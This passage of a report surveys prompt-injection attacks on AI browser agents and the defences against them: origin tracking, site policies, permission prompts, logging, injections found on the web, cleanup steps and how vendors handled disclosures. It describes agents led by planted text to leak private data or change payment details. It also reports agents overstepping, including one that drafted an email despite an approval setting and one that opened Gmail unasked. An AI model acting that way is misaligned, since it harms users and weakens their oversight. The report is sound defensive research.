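The leak rate also depended on the destination. Across all five destinations, Atlas leaked data in 66% of attacks and Comet in 61% to 67%, depending on the model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest. On Google Forms, the two products leaked data in 116 of 120 runs. An attacker can control an entire form, and filling in the requested fields is a normal part of an agent's work on a form.

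Automatically refined attacks succeeded even more often. Against BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, they raised the average success rate on Reddit from 20% to about 54%. Results on saved copies of real pages were broadly similar to those on invented pages.

Without an attacker, whether BrowserOS carried private data to another site depended on the page layout. When it visited the private page and then a clean page on another site, it carried nothing. But when the private page sat in a frame inside the other site's page, and the user asked for a summary of the whole page in a text box there, BrowserOS put private data in the box in every run with all three models. Whether this counts as a violation is debatable, because the user did ask for the whole page. It is still a leak, and an injection detector could not catch it because there is no injection.

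The tests behind these rates favoured the attacker, who never had to get the agent to open the private page. Newer models probably also resist more of these injections, and Atlas has closed. The benchmark is more useful for comparing BrowserOS with and without SOPGuard.

### What a violation rate of zero means

With SOPGuard on, the violation rate in BrowserOS fell to 0.00, both with the attacks and in the framed-page test. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. In one set of tests with GPT-5.4, the average time rose from 34.4 to 36.3 seconds. The labels also cost money because each requires extra work from the model.

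Wang and colleagues found no significant loss of usefulness on four sets of tasks. A small loss could have gone unnoticed, because BrowserOS completed only 16% to 53% of the tasks in the three general sets to begin with, and each comparison rests on five runs.

The researchers treated any transfer the user approved as the user's own act and did not count it as a violation. The count of zero therefore means that no private text crossed between sites without a pop-up. The researchers did not test how many transfers a real person would approve.

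The zero rate was also measured on attacks written without SOPGuard in mind. Attacks designed to defeat it raised the rate slightly, and the more effective ones took many more attempts to develop. Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may be possible. SOPGuard compares origins with ordinary code, but the labels it compares come from a model that has read the attacker's page.

Even so, tracking the data worked better than trying to spot malicious pages. None of the five injection detectors tested had both few misses and few false alarms. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the pages with injections, depending on the site. WebSentinel missed at most 1% but flagged 6% to 44% of clean pages.

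### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google's approach is to decide for each task which sites the agent may use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins that Chrome is designed to keep for each session. The agent may only read from origins on the read-only list, but it may also click and type on those on the read-writable list.

The model that plans the agent's actions proposes an origin, and a separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. The gating function doesn't receive web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly. If a frame comes from an origin that isn't on either list, Chrome leaves it out of the model's input.

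This allows the price comparison that Trail of Bits' rule blocks. Chrome could put one shop on the read-only list and the shop where the bookkeeper wants to buy on the read-writable list. An injection on the read-only shop's page might mislead the agent about prices, but the agent couldn't type her address into a form there. Chrome also lets the model write only web addresses that are already public, to stop the agent from putting private text in them.

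Data can still move from any site on the lists to any writable site, so the protection depends on how well the gating function chooses sites. Choosing is easy when the bookkeeper names the shops, but much harder if she asks her agent to deal with a supplier's latest email, because the email names the sites the task needs and the gating function can't read it. The function may reject the supplier's real invoice portal or accept an attacker's site with a plausible name. Roesner and Kohlbrenner similarly note that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance or how well that determination withstands malicious input.

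Google launched a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list. That may be why Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other origins when the University of Washington tested it two months later. Parker gives no success rates for attacks on the origin lists, but Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of these boundaries.

### Policies supplied by the website

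An origin list can keep the agent off a site, but once the agent is allowed to write there, it can do anything the user can. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension, from researchers mostly at the University of California San Diego, that controls individual actions within a site. Rules about clicks are hard to write because a click at one point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on what the page shows. The request that the browser then sends to the server is much less ambiguous, so ceLLMate checks requests.

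This requires knowing what each request means, so the website publishes an "agent sitemap" that matches its requests to named actions, such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, then write policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition, such as the order costing no more than $50.

Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's task and the descriptions of the available policies, but no web pages. It chooses the sites the task needs and the smallest set of policies for each. The user confirms the choice, which then stays fixed until the user changes it. ceLLMate can also count requests, since an agent with a $50 limit could otherwise place two $49 orders.

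Meng and colleagues tested how well three models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, chose policies for 209 tasks in shopping, travel and software development. The models chose exactly the right set in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the category. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in a value such as a spending limit, getting both the policies and the values right in 26 to 31 of 32 shopping tasks. Some errors gave the agent more permissions than it needed, while others left out a necessary permission and would have stopped the task.

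The researchers tested ceLLMate's blocking on GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it, so the policies allowed the agent only to read and write issues. To represent an agent under an attacker's complete control, they wrote scripts that attempted 12 attacks directly, including stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker as a collaborator. ceLLMate blocked all 12. A sequence of page visits took 7.25% longer with 100 entries in the sitemap and 15% longer with 300.

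Using scripts makes this stronger evidence than a test with a model that might have refused the attack anyway. But every attack needed an action that the policies didn't allow. Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate can't prevent an agent from misusing an allowed action, so an agent with permission to comment could still post a secret in a comment. Unlike SOPGuard, ceLLMate doesn't track where the words came from, so the two would complement each other fairly well.

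The larger obstacle is getting websites to take part. The researchers wrote the 51-action GitLab sitemap themselves, and someone would have to update it whenever the site changed. If a sitemap leaves out an action, that action gets only the protection the browser already had. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to the burden on developers of writing and maintaining these policies, and to the need for the policies to be correct. A bank has good reason to do this work, but the small accounting service the bookkeeper uses may not.

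The design also assumes that the agent can't open local files or use developer tools, and that no malicious extension interferes with requests. Several products in this field don't meet those conditions.

### When the attack and the private data share an origin

Suppose the bookkeeper's mailbox contains a payroll list from a colleague and a message from an attacker. She asks her agent to answer routine mail. It reads both messages, follows the attacker's instructions and starts a reply with the payroll list in it.

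Under Trail of Bits' rule, the browser allows the request to send the reply because it goes to the mailbox, the only origin in the conversation. SOPGuard shows no pop-up because the text and the destination have the same label. Chrome's lists don't block the reply either, because the agent can't answer mail unless the mailbox is writable. Chrome separately tries to get the user's permission before it sends a message, and that might stop the attack.

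No rule based on origins can separate one user's text from another's on the same site, because an origin identifies the website and not the person who wrote the text. Trail of Bits encountered this problem with the Instagram attack, where a stranger's direct message and the user's private conversations were all on instagram.com. SOPBench can't measure this weakness, because in every test the private data and the destination are on different sites.

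Origins can also be too narrow. The bookkeeper's mailbox and file store are separate origins, so SOPGuard interrupts her if the agent copies a sentence from a contract in the file store into an email reply, yet it allows the payroll list to be sent without asking her.

A finer label could record who already has each piece of text. Write *A*(*m*) for the people who sent or received message *m*, and *R* for the recipients of the agent's new message. The agent could use text from *m* without asking only if

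*R* ⊆ *A*(*m*)

The agent would have to ask before sending the payroll list to the attacker, because the attacker never received it. It could quote a supplier's invoice back to that supplier without asking, but it would have to ask before forwarding the invoice to the bookkeeper's manager, even though the bookkeeper could reasonably want that. It could send a summary of several messages without asking only if every recipient had received all of them, so the agent would have to ask much more often about summaries.

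None of these studies tested such a rule. The rule would also require the mail service to supply the names in a form the browser can trust. If the agent read them off the page instead, an attacker could write a false sender into the body of a message. A forged origin weakened one of the defences for agents' memory in a similar way.

Another option is to show the agent less. *AC4A* (2026) describes permissions that cover part of a service, such as one month of a calendar. The user can ask for access in ordinary language and review the permission that the system generates. When the agent works through the browser, the system hides any part of the page that its permissions don't cover, though the user still sees the whole page. In a mailbox, a permission for only colleagues' messages would keep the attacker's email away from the model, but the agent couldn't handle messages from suppliers. These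 permissions can overlap, so removing one doesn't end access to data that another still covers.

Limits on actions work without any labels. The agent could read mail and write drafts but leave the sending to the bookkeeper.

| Rule | Sending the payroll list to the attacker | Answering a supplier about an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' rule | Allowed | Allowed, if the agent opened no attachment |
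| SOPGuard | Allowed with no pop-up | Allowed with no pop-up |
| Labels by sender and recipient | The agent has to ask | Allowed |
| No sending | Blocked unless the user sends the draft | The user has to send the draft |

To limit an action, a system must reliably recognise it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a system in which a model sorted an agent's tools into plain categories such as sending, spending and deleting. When Yan simulated a rule banning one category, the system failed to block 14% of the tools in that category. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. ceLLMate avoids this problem by having websites supply descriptions of what each request does, so it depends on their cooperation.

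### How many questions the user has to answer

SOPGuard prompts the user about transfers between sites, ceLLMate prompts the user to confirm its policies, and Chrome prompts the user before purchases, payments and messages. The protection therefore depends on how often users are prompted and how well they respond.

Suppose the bookkeeper receives 30 invoices a month by email, and her agent enters four details from each into the accounting service. SOPGuard checks each piece of text the agent types, so she would see 120 pop-ups a month if the agent fills in the fields one at a time. All of them would be about data moving from her mailbox to her accounting service, which is what she asked for.

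SOPGuard could prompt the user once and then allow transfers between those two sites for the rest of the task. An injection could then make the agent also move anything else from her mailbox into the accounting service, perhaps into a note that a supplier can read. A pop-up that lists origins may not reveal an attacker's form, because every form on a shared service has the same host name.

ceLLMate asks far less often, with one confirmation before the agent starts. At that point, the user knows what she asked for and no injected page has had a chance to influence the request. However, she has to judge the permissions before she knows what the task will involve, and she may accept a list that is slightly too generous.

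### Whether people answer well

Yan's study gives the most direct evidence. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions the agent proposed went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

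Participants used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest, including all seven that went too far. In the third, participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Design | Average number of questions | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions blocked |
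|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who were asked about every action still approved two in five of the actions they hadn't requested. Asking less often didn't make people more careful. Those who set rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes. When the agent tried to read private messages, 74% of the rule-setters who were asked approved, compared with 35% of the people who were asked about every action.

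The rule-setters may have approved so much more because they felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't establish that. Yan recruited extra people for that group later, so not everyone was randomly assigned. The 67% also covers only the rule-setters who had chosen "ask", so it isn't directly comparable with the results for the other designs.

These figures don't translate directly into success rates for attacks. The agent overstepped by itself, and some of its extra actions were helpful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps rightly. No real money or privacy was at stake. On the other hand, the questions described each action in plain language, and the session lasted only about 11 minutes, so people had little time to tire of them, unlike the bookkeeper, who would already have answered about a hundred pop-ups that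 month.

Answering the questions also takes time. Participants who saw all 18 spent 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, the bookkeeper's 120 pop-ups would take 16 minutes, which might be longer than entering the invoices by hand.

### What the University of Washington studies found

Michael and Roesner (2026), at the University of Washington, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The commercial agents mostly either asked the user for approval repeatedly or let a model approve actions with little explanation.

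With a setting called "Needs approval" switched on, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking. When questioned, it said it had inferred permission from the request. A user who relied on that setting would have thought she was making decisions that the product sometimes made for her. A draft is fairly harmless, but the only way the researchers found to stop this behaviour was to remove Claude's access to the tool.

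ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on OpenAI's machines, offered no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without the user's approval, which the ordinary chat mode required for actions like that, so the browser was the least restricted way into the account.

Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 academic proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Twelve enforced their rules with ordinary code or by asking the user, rather than relying on a model's judgement. None of the twelve both defined its rules formally and required little work from the user.

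Two other studies with authors from the university explore ways to ask users for permission less often. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 20 decisions about sharing data with an assistant. Five of the decisions included data that the task didn't need, to see how people responded to a mistake or manipulation. The researchers then built a model that predicts a user's decisions. Such a model could spare the bookkeeper most of her 120 pop-ups, but if it learns from a person who approves nearly everything, it will presumably approve nearly everything too.

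*Janus*, by Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, compares six designs for a permission assistant, using simulated users. Input from the user improved privacy and security, and help with decisions reduced the user's effort. Fatigue affected the results, and no design was best in every situation. The comparison depends on how closely the simulated users' fatigue resembles that of real people.

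## Detecting a compromise and undoing it

Suppose the bookkeeper pays a supplier on Friday, and the supplier phones a week later to ask where the money is. Her accounting service's log shows that the supplier's account number was changed at 14:05 on the Tuesday before the payment, from her session, on her laptop, through the office internet connection. The log would look the same whether she made the change herself, she asked her agent to make it, or the agent made it because it followed a note on an invoice.

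The user may have no other clue that the agent was hijacked. In Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome and Comet, the user still got the answer they had asked for. Security teams often look for a login from an unfamiliar place, but an attacker who works through the agent never logs in.

### Telling an agent from a person

A website can sometimes detect that a visitor is an AI agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven browser agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site built for the study. An agent on the user's own computer uses an ordinary browser and connection, so its typing, scrolling and mouse movement reveal much more than its browser and connection do. A classifier trained on these behavioural differences detected all seven agents, while the commercial bot detection from Cloudflare, a website security company, detected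 one.

In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues added details of the network connection and the timing of requests. Using the complete record of each visit to their own test site, they separated six agents from people and web crawlers with 100% accuracy. The classifier's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was a little over 60% after only three requests, and an agent might already have submitted a form by then.

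These results may not hold for a busy service. FP-Agent recorded 546 visits by students and kept a fifth of its data for testing, which is about 109 human visits. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of human visits would have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of those 109. At a bank with a million human visits a day, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

Recognising an agent doesn't reveal whether it has been hijacked, because it clicks and types the same way whoever is directing it. If the attacker's script sends the requests itself, there may be no clicks or typing to measure.

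Agents could also identify themselves. With Web Bot Auth, an emerging mechanism, an agent cryptographically signs part of each request, and the website checks the signature. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria point out that this is voluntary and that not all agents identify themselves. That is a serious weakness against someone who builds a bot to scrape websites, but it matters less for hijacking, because the hijacked agent usually belongs to a legitimate company that could sign its requests. The bookkeeper shares a browser with her agent, though, so the browser would have to sign the agent's requests, including those from any script the agent started, and leave hers unsigned.

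### Records that would explain Tuesday's change

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The accounting service's log | Her session changed the account number at 14:05 | Whether she or the agent did it |
| A signed agent identity | The agent sent the request | Whether she had asked for the change |
| The agent's action log | The agent saved the form while summarising an invoice | What led it to do so |
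| The source of each instruction | The new number came from a note on the invoice | Whether the supplier or an intruder wrote the note |

The software that carries out the agent's actions should write the action log, because a hijacked model can give a false account of what it did. Hossen's test server did this by counting approvals itself. The log should also include any script the agent ran, since the entry "ran a script" could stand for two hundred requests.

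The log of the agent's actions needs to be stored where the agent can't change it. NebuSec's researchers broke into the container that holds Meta's Muse agent and could alter the user's conversations. They could presumably have altered an action log stored there too.

The source of an instruction is the hardest thing to record, but software can reliably record what the model had read before each action. If the invoice note was the only outside text that contained the new account number, the bookkeeper knows where the agent got it. If the agent had read forty emails that mentioned the number, she has to check all forty. These records would contain copies of private pages, so keeping them for years creates a new risk. But deleting them after a week would erase the evidence of where the agent got a false memory that it acts on three weeks later.

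Companies can use searches published by Microsoft (2026) to find links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, where the prompt tries to plant something in the assistant's memory. The searches look through email, Teams messages and records of clicked links. A match shows that an employee received or clicked such a link, but doesn't show whether the assistant saved anything. The sample searches cover a week and can extend to 30 days.

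Browsing history is a poor substitute for a proper log, since an attacker can plant entries in it.

### Attempts found outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks on browser agents described so far, using their own accounts and test data. The evidence from ordinary use consists mostly of counts of injections that people have left for AI systems to find.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, is by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks. Google followed in April with a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched two databases of internet-connected servers and about half of Common Crawl's archive for one month.

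| Search | Where it looked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Links in email over 60 days | 50 distinct prompts aimed at assistants' memories, from 31 companies |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | 22 techniques, with 12 live cases described |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages | A 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 |
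| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses and the two server databases | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages |

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages in the public archive alone, or about eight in every million. The sites' own operators placed 81% of these injections. Common aims across the whole collection were to protect content from AI systems, identify bots or improve a business's reputation. Only 220 injections in the archive, or 1.8%, came from visitors' contributions, such as comments. Several of the browser-agent demonstrations used this route.

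Some attempts were more hostile. Four of the 12 cases that Unit 42 describes tried to make an agent spend money or send the user to a payment page. In its wider data, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). An instruction to delete a database is harmless unless the system that reads it has access to one. Google found simple destructive commands but considered them unlikely to succeed. It saw only a few attempts to steal data, and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Google doesn't give the counts behind its 32% rise, so the number of malicious pages could still be small.

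All the prompts Microsoft found came from real businesses, including one security vendor, and were instructions for assistants to remember the business as a trusted source. Microsoft counted the links but did not count the memories they changed, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed the injections the team had collected. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received a page as plain text. It fell to 0.2–1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The models were summarising pages, so these rates don't show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

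None of these searches found a user whose browser agent had been hijacked. Unit 42's most elaborate case was a scam advertisement with 24 injections on one page, aimed at systems that review advertisements. Even in that case, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a system in use.

That is weak evidence that nobody has been harmed. The web archives contain no private mailboxes or shared documents and little social media, and many of the strongest demonstrations began in those places. The searches also relied on known phrases, so they would miss an injection worded in a new way. And a victim like the bookkeeper might blame the supplier, or herself. Large-scale theft would probably have produced complaints that someone could trace to a common cause, so the evidence fits occasional unnoticed attacks better than widespread ones.

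### What each cleanup step removes

A user who suspects an attack has to undo it in several places, because the services store sessions, permissions and memories separately.

| Step | What it removes | What it leaves | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the tab | A script still running in that page | Changes already saved on a server | How browsers run page scripts |
| Sign out everywhere | Open sessions, normally including copied ones | Shared files, and any password or sign-in method the attacker has | Google on sharing |
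| Change the password | Use of the old password, and most apps that read Google mail | Shared files, Google apps with only calendar access, many server-based Microsoft apps, and GitHub webhooks | Google, Microsoft and GitHub, with Nylas on calendar access |
| Revoke apps and shares | Further access by that app or person | Copies already taken, edits already made, and anyone else the attacker invited | Google and Microsoft |
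| Remove webhooks | Future messages through that webhook | Data already sent, and other kinds of access | GitHub and Slack |
| Clear agent memory | The saved entries | Old chats or files that could recreate them, and all account access | Microsoft, for Copilot |
| Clear history | Planted history entries | Agent memory and all account access | Zenity |

On some services, such as Microsoft's, an administrator who signs a user out can also cut off apps by revoking the user's refresh tokens.

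No step brings back data that has already left, and none restores a supplier's old account number. The order matters too, because an attacker who still has access can undo the earlier steps. For the bookkeeper, a sensible order would be:

1. Stop any payments that are due, and check the bank details by phoning suppliers on numbers she already had.
2. Turn off the agent and close its tabs. If the attacker's code may have run on the computer itself, use another device for everything that follows.
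3. Save the evidence before deleting anything, including the agent's chat, its memory entries, the browsing history and the list of apps with access.
4. Secure the mailbox from a browser without the agent. Change the password, sign out everywhere, then remove unfamiliar forwarding rules, delegates, apps and sign-in methods.
5. Do the same for the other accounts the agent could reach, starting with those that accept emailed codes. If it could read a password manager, replace the passwords stored there.
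6. Remove unfamiliar shares, collaborators and webhooks in each account, and check for records the attacker may have edited.
7. Delete the chat or document that carried the injection, then the memory entries, then the history. Turn the agent back on only after that.

The mailbox needs to be secured before the other accounts because an attacker who can still read it could intercept their reset codes. Cleaning the agent's memory can wait as long as the agent stays off.

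Sometimes the user can't start undoing a compromise right away. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity's attack on 1Password locked the user out of the vault. That user would have to recover the account before changing anything in it.

### How vendors handled the reports

| Finding | Vendor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Koi's forged instructions | Anthropic | Patched in 20 days |
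| Zenity's email attack | Anthropic | Closed as informative, and unpatched when Zenity published |
| Zenity's WhatsApp and Amazon attacks | OpenAI | Acknowledged, but unpatched when Zenity published |
| Zenity's access to local files | Perplexity | Patched, but Zenity bypassed the fix twice |
| LayerX's credential theft | OpenAI | Fixed, according to LayerX |
| | Anthropic | Attempted a fix that failed, according to LayerX |
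| | Perplexity | Closed without action |
| | Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | No reply |
| Washington's cross-origin theft | Brave, Google and Microsoft | Acknowledged |
| | OpenAI | Declined, because the report had no full injection attack |
| Forever Security's BragJack | Google | Patched, and paid $7,000 |
| | Microsoft | Patched |
| | Perplexity | Paid $7,000 |
| | Anthropic | Paid $600 |

Anthropic's responses to reports varied more than a single policy would suggest. It quickly patched the flaw Koi reported with an exact check on which site could send the extension instructions. Zenity's attack began with text in an email that the model followed, so no equally simple check would remove the cause. Companies may accept a report more readily when they can identify the code that needs changing, but that can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI fixed LayerX's attack, which also worked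 through the model.

The first of Zenity's two reports described how to get the extension to run an attacker's script. Anthropic closed it as "informative", which generally means a company has noted a report but doesn't plan to act on it as a vulnerability. The second report, sent on 12 January 2026, showed that the same weakness could lead to account takeover. HackerOne closed it as a duplicate the next day, and Anthropic later ruled it ineligible. The duplicate label was understandable because the cause was the same, but it meant that evidence of much greater harm didn't get a separate decision.

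The action classifier that Anthropic added in August 2026 might now block the attack, though Zenity reports no test of that.

OpenAI shut down Atlas a few days after Zenity published. The shutdown ended the risk to Atlas users but did not show whether OpenAI could have fixed the weakness.

### Product flaw or accepted risk

Vendors can reasonably argue that these attacks use the product as designed. People want an agent that reads outside content and acts in their accounts, and SecurityWeek gives this as the reason Atlas had no easy patch. A fix for one injected message may not stop the next one. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". On that view, a company should keep testing and lowering the attacks' success rate, and marking individual reports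 as fixed or unfixed has limited value.

On the opposing side, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* argues that a stolen credential is just as useful to an attacker whether it came from an injection or a conventional software flaw. Companies also choose what their agents can reach. Anthropic could have required separate approval before its extension ran scripts, and Perplexity's attempt to block access to local files shows that it considered at least that access unnecessary.

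Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told Calcalist that the problem is "not a bug we can patch away", because agents dismantle the boundary between websites. He means this as a criticism of the design, but a vendor could use the same words to justify closing a report. Zenity, which announced $125 million in new funding that week, sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe vendors can't solve the problem themselves. That is a reason to be careful with its general claims, but it doesn't undermine the demonstrations.

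A flaw's label affects what users find out about it. A conventional flaw usually gets a public identifier, a patch and an agreed publication date. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers for flaws in coding agents without disclosing them publicly. Anthropic did patch the flaw Koi found in the Claude Chrome extension, which had about three million users, but even then VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* found no Anthropic release note confirming which version first contained the fix.

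If vendors accept the risk, users have to manage it. Zenity's Stav Cohen, quoted by Notebookcheck, advises people to assume the agent will be hijacked and to take away everything it doesn't need. Notebookcheck suggests keeping the agent out of the main mailbox and cloud services. That is sound advice, but following it would remove most of the bookkeeper's reason for having an agent.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. No known patch makes a model immune to injection, so it makes sense to treat that weakness as a continuing risk and publish how often attacks succeed. But letting an agent share an entire Drive without a specific confirmation is a design decision that a company can change. 1Password denied that its product had a vulnerability but still gave users a way to turn off the automatic sign-in.
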